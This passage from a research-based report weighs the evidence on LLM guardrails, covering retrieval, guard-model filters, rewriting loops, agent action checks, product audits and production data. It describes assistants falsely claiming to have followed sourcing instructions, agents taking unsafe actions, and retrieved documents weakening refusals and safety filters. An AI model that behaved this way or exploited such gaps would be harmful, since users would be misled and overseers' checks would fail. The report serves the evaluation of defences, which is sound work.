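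The case for confirmation rests on this kind of reasoning and on expert advice. OpenAI's recommendation, described earlier, to rate each tool by risk and have people oversee large refunds includes no figure for how many wrong actions reviewers catch. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, which reports on the 2025 clinical study, also calls for human oversight to remain central, but the experiment measured the effect of prompts and temperature, not of a doctor's review. A developer can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding a few deliberately wrong payments to the approval queue, with the transfers disabled, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

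## Guardrails in combination

Developers often test each guardrail alone and then run several together. The combination can achieve less than the separate results suggest, because one guardrail may change the input to another or catch only what another already stops. Retrieval, for example, can weaken both the model's own refusals and the filters around it.

### Retrieved documents and refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using prompts that contain no documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models still refuse when given retrieved documents. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first alone and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to answer only from those. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers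 markedly more often with the documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Harmful paragraphs explain little of this, because only 5.3% of the searches returned any. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
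| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma-7B seems to become slightly safer when given harmless documents, but it also declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in them, so it was probably just bad at using the documents.

An and colleagues noticed two patterns in the unsafe answers. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as using a text on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Sometimes it added facts from memory that it had withheld when it had no documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests that models learned to refuse. The instruction also changed when documents were added, so it may account for part of the effect, but probably not all of it, since unsafe answers became more common as the number of documents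 grew.

A later experiment only partly supports the finding. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five newer open models on 346 harmful questions, using documents chosen by the researchers so that search quality could not affect the results. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe.

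The models gave the fewest unsafe answers when the documents were on unrelated subjects, partly because they often declined for lack of information, without objecting to the request. Such refusals offer little protection because they stop once a search finds the information. Qwen-2.5-7B correctly answered 2.3% of the harmful questions with unrelated documents and 82.9% when a document contained the answer.

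Both studies used guard models as judges, which adds some uncertainty. In the second study, three judges rated the same answers and flagged between 14% and 20% of them, and the study counted an answer as unsafe if two judges agreed. It also covered only fairly small open models, because computing power was limited and commercial providers' terms forbid such questions. Still, a developer who tests refusals with retrieval switched off may learn little about how the finished application will behave.

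### Retrieved documents and filters

A guard model may also receive the retrieved documents if the application passes it the whole prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* measured how often this changes the verdict. Five guard models (three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models) classified 6,795 harmful queries with and without five passages from Wikipedia. They then classified answers from eight language models, again with and without the passages. The verdict should not have changed, since the query or answer was the same in both conditions.

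| | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guard models | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

The last figure for output filters comes from 150 changed verdicts that the researchers checked by hand. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input filter. 24% of its verdicts changed, about nine in ten of them for the worse, so it missed roughly 19 more harmful queries in every hundred. As an output filter, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards.

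On 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, the documents changed about 14% of the input filters' verdicts, but only a third of these changes were for the worse. The documents therefore mostly pushed the filters towards "safe", which removes false alarms but adds misses, much like an unintended increase in the blocking threshold.

A filter built on a language model is open to this because all the text in its prompt affects its verdict, including the documents, even when it is instructed to judge only the query. Developers also train guard models largely on plain questions and answers, so a query followed by several pages of encyclopaedia text is unlike most of their training data. The study suggests that guard models may associate informative prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated. A word list has neither problem because it looks for the same words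 regardless of the surrounding text.

One document was enough to cause most of the changes in verdict, and adding more made little difference. Two remedies helped only slightly. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for inputs and about 1.5 points for outputs. A prompt telling the guard models to ignore the documents made some of them more stable, but for four of the five input filters it also raised the share of remaining changes that were for the worse.

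The simplest solution is to give the filter only the user's message, or only the message and the answer. The hotel assistant, for example, can check a guest's question before it searches the policy files. It then needs a separate check for instructions hidden in those files, because the first filter doesn't receive them.

### Blocking or rewriting a failed answer

When a check rejects an answer, the application can discard it and ask the model again, or it can have the answer rewritten. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared these options. All three work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the system they tested. Its rewriting loop has four steps:

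1. An evaluator scores the answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy, reliability and transparency, and explains what is wrong.
2. If the overall score is below 7, the application sends the answer and the explanation to a rewriting model.
3. The rewriting model produces a new version.
4. The evaluator scores the new version. If it fails, the loop repeats, up to three times in all.

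In block-and-retry, the original model gets up to three new attempts but never learns why its answer failed.

GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 4,276 answers, and 426 of them (10.0%) scored below 7. The table shows what happened to those 426. An LLM judge rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original answers averaged 4.70.

| Method | Reached the standard | Reached it on five qualities only | Usefulness |
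|---|---|---|---|
| Block and retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Original model rewrites, with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites, with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The difference between 49.1% and 96.9% has two causes, because the most successful method added feedback and also used a separate model to do the rewriting. When the original model did the rewriting, feedback raised the success rate by only 11 points, and the average final score was no higher than with plain retries (6.71 versus 6.72). The other 37 points and the 22.3% loss of usefulness came with the separate model, which was instructed to satisfy all eight qualities.

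The middle column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which between 82% and 93% of the original answers failed. On the other five qualities, plain retries did much better, and the full system's advantage shrank from 48 points to 17. The headline figures therefore overstate how much a company that cares mainly about safety and accuracy would gain from rewriting.

A further problem is that the same evaluator guides the rewriting and scores the result. If it gives high marks to answers that include a disclaimer, its feedback will lead the rewriting model to add one, and the score will rise even if the answer is no safer. The 96.9% therefore shows how often the system satisfied its own evaluator. The same weakness affected the groundedness experiment in which Qwen chose the claims to repair and then judged the repairs.

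Random variation in the scores could also inflate all three success rates. The 426 answers were in the test because they had scored low once, and some would probably pass a second scoring unchanged. Re-scoring the original answers would show how many. The system's fast and thorough scoring methods agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator may be biased and call for a comparison with human experts.

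### Checks before tool use

The same study tested checks on assistants that can take actions. Verma and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration, and ran each with all four models. In one arrangement, the evaluator checked only the assistant's text and stopped the action if the text failed. In another, it checked the proposed action before it ran, including the tool and its inputs, along with the user's request and the assistant's reasoning. In a third, the assistant could also revise its plan after an action was blocked.

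| Check | Runs with an unsafe action | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 16.8% | 8.0% |
| Assistant's text | 8.1% | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| Proposed action | 7.7% | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| Proposed action, with revised plan | 7.1% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The reported 33% reduction is a fall from 10.6% to 7.1%, or 3.5 fewer unsafe actions per hundred runs. Checking the action without revising the plan gave a 27% reduction. The differences between the three kinds of check could be due to chance, so the experiment supports using a check but doesn't show that checking the action works better than the alternatives.

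The best check also seems to depend on the model. Reading the text worked very well for Claude, which, according to Verma and colleagues, tends not to act when it refuses in words. It worked less well for GPT-5.3, which had the highest rate of unsafe actions even though its written answers failed less often than GPT-5.2's. The study did not test both checks together.

The checks had little visible effect on usefulness. The assistants completed 70–71% of tasks in every arrangement, and the checks raised false alarms in about 2% of cases. But in system administration, the rate of unsafe actions fell only from 21.5% to 16.5% with a check and a revised plan, so assistants for such tasks still need limited permissions.

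### What each layer adds

Few published studies test a full stack of guardrails with and without each layer. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) surveyed 19 layered defences against prompt injection. Sixteen had been tested with some parts removed or isolated, but only one had been tested with every combination of layers. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes an experiment that would switch off one safety layer at a time, but leaves it for future work. No published study appears to report how much each layer adds to the effect, delay and cost of a complete application's guardrails.

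*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a yes-or-no question, as a filter for a very small Qwen model. The test used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Jev blocked a prompt when the probability of harm it returned reached a set threshold.

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
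|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.9 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.9, with output review | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The input filter did nearly all the blocking. The output review, which covered prompts that Jev had scored between 0.3 and 0.9, stopped seven more answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. Changing the input filter's threshold stopped more answers to harmful prompts, with the same number of refusals and no second layer. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned all the thresholds together, the two-layer version did slightly better, answering 3.9% of harmful prompts. This advantage disappeared when they chose the thresholds on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

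The second layer was weak because it received only the prompts that were difficult for the first, and because it checked each answer without the question. It blocked 7 of 36 answers to harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of 43 answers to harmless ones (14%), so it barely distinguished between the two. "Answered" does not always mean that the model gave harmful help, since a researcher who read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model judged 6 of them safe.

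In Yang's study of checks on software agents, three Claude models acting as judges together failed to stop 32 of 560 dangerous actions. Yang also counted the misses with a fourth layer added. These counts can be compared with the predictions below, which assume that layers fail independently and so multiply the 32 by each added layer's own miss rate.

| Fourth layer | Miss rate alone | Still missed if independent | Actually missed |
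|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as another judge | 9.8% | 3 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| 174 fixed rules | 13.9% | 4 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

The rules were less accurate than the fourth judge but caught more than twice as many of the remaining actions. Together, the rules and a single judge missed 1.3% of dangerous actions, compared with a predicted rate of about 1.4%. Adding more rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no actions that any group of three judges had missed. Improving one layer therefore does not necessarily make the whole stack safer.

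The close match for rules may not hold elsewhere. The test actions came from the project that developed the rules, and the developers had added rules after seeing some of those actions. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not target. On actions collected by another team, the rules and the judges missed many of the same actions, though the overlap was smaller than between two judges. Nobody in the tests was trying to evade the rules.

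A careful ablation can still mislead if it doesn't specify what happens to the inputs that the removed layer would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş showed this with their own gateway, which passes borderline inputs to a final classifier and blocks any input that nothing clears. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on how the gateway handled the inputs the classifier would have judged. When they kept the classifier running but fixed its verdict, it could affect at most 152 decisions. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier barely changed the results, because the surrounding rules left so few decisions to the classifier.

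### Delay and cost

When checks run one after another, their delays add up, while checks that run at the same time take only as long as the slowest. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that one call to a production guard model typically took 19–25 milliseconds and that nine in ten calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network delays. Five such calls in a row would typically add about a tenth of a second. AWS's logic check takes 5 to 15 seconds, so adding it would make the other delays negligible.

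Sending only some cases to a second layer avoids most of the extra calls. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, 79 of 970 prompts needed output review, so the application made 1.08 calls to Jev per prompt instead of up to two. Output review stopped one additional answer to a harmful prompt for about every 11 reviews. They did not measure delay or monetary cost.

The same applies to rewriting. If 10% of answers fail and each takes two rounds of rewriting, as was typical in the RAIL Guard test, the application makes one evaluation call for every answer and four more for each one that fails, or about 1.4 extra calls per answer. Most of these calls check answers that were already acceptable. The guard in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* instead checks the user's input and, if it finds a problem, gives the model advice for a second attempt. This doubles the model's work on flagged inputs, but if the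 guard flags 1% of inputs, the model's total work rises by only 1%. For the other 99%, the guard's check is the only added delay.

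## Audits of finished products and randomised trials with users

Outsiders can rarely run an ablation on a commercial product, because they can't switch off its parts. They can still audit it to measure the error rate of the whole product, including the effect of any guardrails the vendor has never described.

An audit rarely shows which part of the product failed. Vendors can also replace the model or rewrite the prompt without notice, so the audited version may no longer exist by the time the results appear.

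An audit also cannot show how many of a product's errors end up in a legal brief or a medical record, because users may notice some of them first. Measuring that number requires a randomised trial with users.

### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three RAG products sold to American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

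The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the tests, so they could not pick questions afterwards to make a product look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice papers for the bar exam. Another 70 depended on the court or the date, 22 contained a false assumption about the law, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

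The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A correct answer that covered only part of the question still counted as accurate if its citations were sound.

This definition is stricter than a groundedness check. If the search returns a ruling from the wrong state and the model summarises it faithfully, the answer passes a groundedness check but counts as hallucinated in the audit.

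| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | just over one in six |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. A fourth evaluator, using only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time. That leaves some doubt about individual grades, but not enough to explain the large gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

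Ask Practical Law AI's figure in the last column is similar to Lexis+ AI's mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. It did so because it searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers instead of the full body of cases and statutes. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 45% of Westlaw's and almost half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Magesh and colleagues found that neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 by this measure.

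Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, lengthening its answers to 350 words would raise its share of hallucinated answers from 21% to about 31%. Length therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between the two products.

Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but the audit can't show how much of the fall from 43% to 33% comes from retrieval. The researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", and such an instruction can make a model answer questions it should decline, as GPT-5-mini did when told to guess. Some of Westlaw's advantage may therefore come from declining more often.

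### What "hallucination-free" meant

LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and in February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for its claim.

Much of the disagreement comes from what "hallucination" means. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined it as any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. The LexisNexis claim is defensible if it means only that the links lead to real documents, which may not support the answer.

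When asked for notable opinions written by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case with a real citation, but another judge had written the opinion. In another test, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for a rule about fraudulent loans when the court had held the opposite. A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read the ruling to find these errors.

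The researchers tested all three products between March and May 2024, when each had been on the market for less than eight months. The results are good evidence that the vendors' claims were too strong at the time, but weak evidence of how the products perform today.

### Newer tests of legal tools

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested three smaller legal research tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) and ChatGPT in July 2025. LLRX reports that the legal tools answered 78–81% of questions accurately, ChatGPT 80% and a comparison group of lawyers 69%.

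The lawyers' score is the most useful addition, because the Stanford audit had no human comparison. A product that gets a fifth of its answers wrong may be an improvement for a lawyer who would otherwise get nearly a third wrong, but only if the lawyer treats the product's answers as cautiously as their own first attempts.

ChatGPT searched the web by default, so its result compares open web search with the vendors' legal databases and doesn't show that retrieval is useless. Overall accuracy was almost the same for both. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of several states' laws, which resembles the weakness on jurisdiction in the Stanford results.

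The test did not include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products, so it can't show whether they have improved. Subtracting its accuracy scores from 100% also doesn't give figures comparable to the Stanford hallucination rates, because an incomplete answer can lower the accuracy score without stating anything false.

The evidence on questions that contain a false assumption is mixed. Lexis+ AI and the other tools in the Stanford audit were most accurate on these questions, although there were only 22 of them. In Anna Guo's test of tools for company lawyers, which LLRX also describes, most tools went along with the false assumption. Her questions were about the contents of documents rather than the law, which may explain the difference.

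### Broadcasters' audit of news answers

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a much larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters had put 30 questions from real audiences to each assistant in late May and early June, in 14 languages.

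The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorial comment not found in the source. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025), a participating broadcaster. The table shows the share of answers with at least one significant problem and the share with a significant sourcing problem.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
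|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the headline average falls from 45% to about 34%. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers, so Gemini was not clearly worse at getting facts right.

Gemini's sourcing score may partly reflect how the broadcasters asked. Each broadcaster began its questions with a request for its own reporting, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often attributed its information to that broadcaster but linked to another source or to none. The journalists found unsupported claims of this kind in 54% of its answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. Few people phrase their questions this way, so ordinary users may see the problem less often. But developers who rely on instructions about sources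 also run the risk that an assistant will falsely claim to have followed them.

Many of the factual errors involved outdated information, which web search is supposed to prevent. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. In another answer, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006, almost 20 years earlier. A filter on publication dates could have caught the vaccine error but not Copilot's error about the pope, because Copilot already had the date of his death.

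Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the wording or attribution of the quotation. An application could catch many altered quotations with a simple program that searches the source for the same words, without using a language model.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including extra ones on local topics. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 but none a year later, as they adopted live web search. NewsGuard believes that this contributed to a rise in false answers. If that is correct, vendors used retrieval as a reason to remove refusals, another guardrail, and users lost some of the benefit of retrieval.

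The error rate varied with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of questions, and an assistant that answers questions about a museum's opening hours should have an error rate well below 45%.

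The journalists' ratings warrant caution. Hiding which assistant wrote an answer prevents favouritism between assistants, but it does not prevent bias against AI summaries in general. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome. Their report calls for more control over how AI companies use news, and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The broadcasters did not score human-written news summaries by the same standards, so the share of those with a significant problem is unknown.

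### Whether news answers have improved

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison on the BBC's own questions alone. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be likely through chance alone. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the improvement. Gemini's accuracy improved the most, with significant problems falling from 46% of answers to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement.

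The Polish research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa repeated the international study and presented its findings in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the results as similar to those from other languages and countries. This makes it less likely that the problems were specific to the original broadcasters or their questions.

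Later audits may be finding a different kind of fault. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, which can lend credibility to conspiracy theories. A groundedness checker would probably miss this, because each claim may be true and supported by its source.

### A randomised trial with law students

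In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools improve legal work. Upper-level law students used Vincent AI, a legal research product with RAG; o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model; or no AI.

Each student did six tasks of the kind that law firms give to junior lawyers, such as writing a legal memo, drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. They did two with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two unaided (Michigan Law, 2025). This design reduces the effect of differences in ability between students. The researchers also assigned the tools at random, so a difference between conditions can't simply reflect stronger students choosing a particular tool. They graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

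Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. A gain of 100% means finishing work of the same quality in half the time. The tools were especially helpful for writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints, and o1-preview added depth to the students' legal analysis.

Vincent did not increase hallucinations in the submitted work. In the preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent had roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI, whereas o1-preview introduced some. The productivity figures in the preprint differ from those in the published version, so the 2025 ranges that many articles quote are out of date. Clio, which now sells Vincent, reports in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that the published version covers 137 students, up from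 the 127 in reports on the preprint.

The trial did not test retrieval separately, so it does not establish that retrieval prevented the hallucinations. Vincent and o1-preview differ in their underlying model, instructions, interface and access to legal sources. Isolating the effect of retrieval would have required switching off Vincent's search for some of the work. The trial supports the narrower claim that students using Vincent did better work than unaided students without adding more false statements.

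Even that claim about hallucinations is less certain than the gains in quality, because false statements in submitted work are probably rare. The 137 students did two tasks each per condition, so each condition had at most 274 pieces of work. If four contained a hallucination without AI and eight did with Vincent, the rate would have doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The result is also compatible with the high error rates in the Stanford audit, because the audit counted errors in the product's answers, while the trial counted errors that remained in the students' work. Vincent's answers may have contained few errors, or the students may have caught many of them. Comparing each student's final text with the answers they received from the tool would help to show which.

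Two Minnesota law firms and the universities' law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and Vincent's owner supplied free access but no money. The tools date from 2024. The participants were students, who may check sources more or less carefully than lawyers working for a client under a deadline. The improvement may therefore differ for practising lawyers using current products.

### Whether users check the answers

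How many errors cause harm depends on the user as well as the product:

share of questions that end in an accepted error = product's error rate × share of its errors that the user accepts

Users can accept wrong answers at a high rate. Lawyers Weekly's *Cognitive surrender* (2026) describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant. When the assistant gave a wrong but confident answer, people accepted it 80% of the time. At that rate, users of a legal tool that hallucinated on 17% of questions would accept wrong answers to about 14% of all questions.

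That calculation is only an illustration. The participants in the experiment had less to lose than a lawyer, who answers to a court and a client, and they had no cited cases to look up. But they could check an answer using only the logic problem itself, whereas a lawyer checking a legal claim may have to read a long judgment.

A guardrail can also change how much users check a product's answers. Suppose a product answers 20% of questions wrongly and users accept half of those answers, so 10% of questions end in an accepted error. The vendor then adds retrieval, which halves the error rate to 10%. If users come to trust the product more and accept 90% of its wrong answers, the share of questions that end in an accepted error falls only to 9%, even though retrieval worked as designed.

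Trust in AI answers is fairly high among people who use them. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of those who don't (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*). Use may create trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. BBC research found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

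Citations only help people who open them, and surveys suggest that many don't. The Decoder reports that 4% of respondents in 27 countries or territories always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the 4% is a share of all respondents and only about 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week. If every frequent clicker was also a weekly user, the rate among weekly users could be as high as 40%.

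*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that, among ChatGPT users alone, one in four say they click through to links. Even this figure doesn't measure how many users check the answers, because people may click to read more, remember clicking more often than they did, or open a page without comparing it with the answer.

Some of the journalists in the news audit suspected that citations might even discourage checking by making an answer look well researched. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of thoroughness but don't support the claims. In one answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The others included a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012. These examples of poor citations don't measure how readers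 react to them.

Surveys can't show whether citations or warnings make people more careful, because those who choose to check sources may be more careful anyway. A better test would randomly assign people to see the same mix of right and wrong answers with citations, with a warning or with neither. It would have to count both the right answers people rejected and the wrong ones they accepted.

Using AI doesn't always leave people less able to work without it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a later randomised trial, also involving Schwarcz, in which law students used AI to combine legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Students who used it early in the process did better later, even after the researchers took it away. The discussion also covers risks in using AI for revision, so when people use AI may matter as much as whether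 they use it.

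## Records from systems in use

Companies that run LLM applications have records of their systems' responses to real users, so they can measure a guardrail's effect on ordinary traffic. They tend to publish a percentage reduction without the underlying error rates. Court decisions and incident databases describe individual failures in more detail.

### DoorDash's support assistant

The American delivery company DoorDash uses an LLM assistant to answer support questions from its couriers. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, explain that the assistant summarises the courier's problem, searches for similar past cases and adds to its prompt the help articles that resolved them.

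A guardrail then checks each reply, first by measuring how closely it resembles passages in the help articles. If the match is poor, a language model checks whether the reply is grounded, fits the conversation and complies with company policy. When a reply fails, the application can try again or pass the courier to a human agent. DoorDash had tested a more sophisticated guardrail model, but it was too slow and expensive.

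Jia and colleagues, all of DoorDash, report that the guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't give the rates before and after, the number of replies examined or the period covered, so the absolute reduction is unknown. DoorDash was also improving its help articles, search and prompts, which may explain part of the change. Passing couriers to human agents also prevents hallucinations, but nobody outside the company knows how often that happened.

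The first stage may miss many errors, because similarity to the source detected hallucinations only slightly better than chance in Shen's test. DoorDash has staff read random samples of conversations, which may catch some of these errors.

*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, January 2026) reported another 90% reduction at DoorDash, this time without a new filter. Staff had noticed the assistant misreading data fields and suggesting policies that didn't exist. They suspected that it was losing track among the raw records in its prompt, so they added a step that condenses those records into a structured summary of the case. They tested dozens of versions in simulated conversations, where one language model played the customer and another judged whether the assistant had hallucinated.

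The 90% comes from these simulations. The developers built the test from conversations in which the assistant had failed and also used it to choose between versions, so the figure could overstate the effect on ordinary conversations. Warne and colleagues write that the result "carried over into production". DoorDash normally introduces changes through an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Each group's error rate would be far better evidence than the simulation, but the company hasn't published these rates.

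The two reductions cannot validly be combined into one of 99%, because the 2024 figure is for a filter on replies to couriers, while the 2026 system also serves customers and looks up their orders. The two teams may also have defined hallucination differently.

### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

To protect ChatGPT users in distress, OpenAI trains its models to respond supportively and suggest professional help, and uses classifiers to block replies that go against this training. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. Parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so a model that correctly suggested a crisis line at first might later give a reply it should have withheld.

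The classifiers are then the next defence, but OpenAI said they had let through some content that they should have blocked, usually because they rated its severity too low. It did not say how often either weakness occurred.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that can switch to a more careful model for individual messages on sensitive topics, according to its head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). On 3 October, the company updated the default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

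Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that that reduction applies to live traffic, and that the update also expanded access to crisis lines and prompted users to take breaks. OpenAI measured the reduction itself. It made so many changes at about the same time that we can't tell from the figure how much each one contributed.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That means unacceptable responses fell by 61% and 94%, respectively. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, as it explains in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, so these error rates are not typical of ordinary use. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses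 and found that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic ones than the older GPT-4o. Because this compares two models, it doesn't isolate the effect of the October changes.

The Decoder also reports OpenAI's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A success rate above 95% can't rise by half, so the two claims must come from different tests. OpenAI gave no starting rates for the later improvements.

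OpenAI introduced safety summaries to address risks that emerge over several conversations. These are short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in later chats for a limited time. In internal tests with them, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could lead the model to repeat a misjudgment in later conversations.

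OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful preference for responses with or without them. Few companies publish such a check. The average could still hide a small group of users whom the system wrongly treats as at risk.

### Three documented failures

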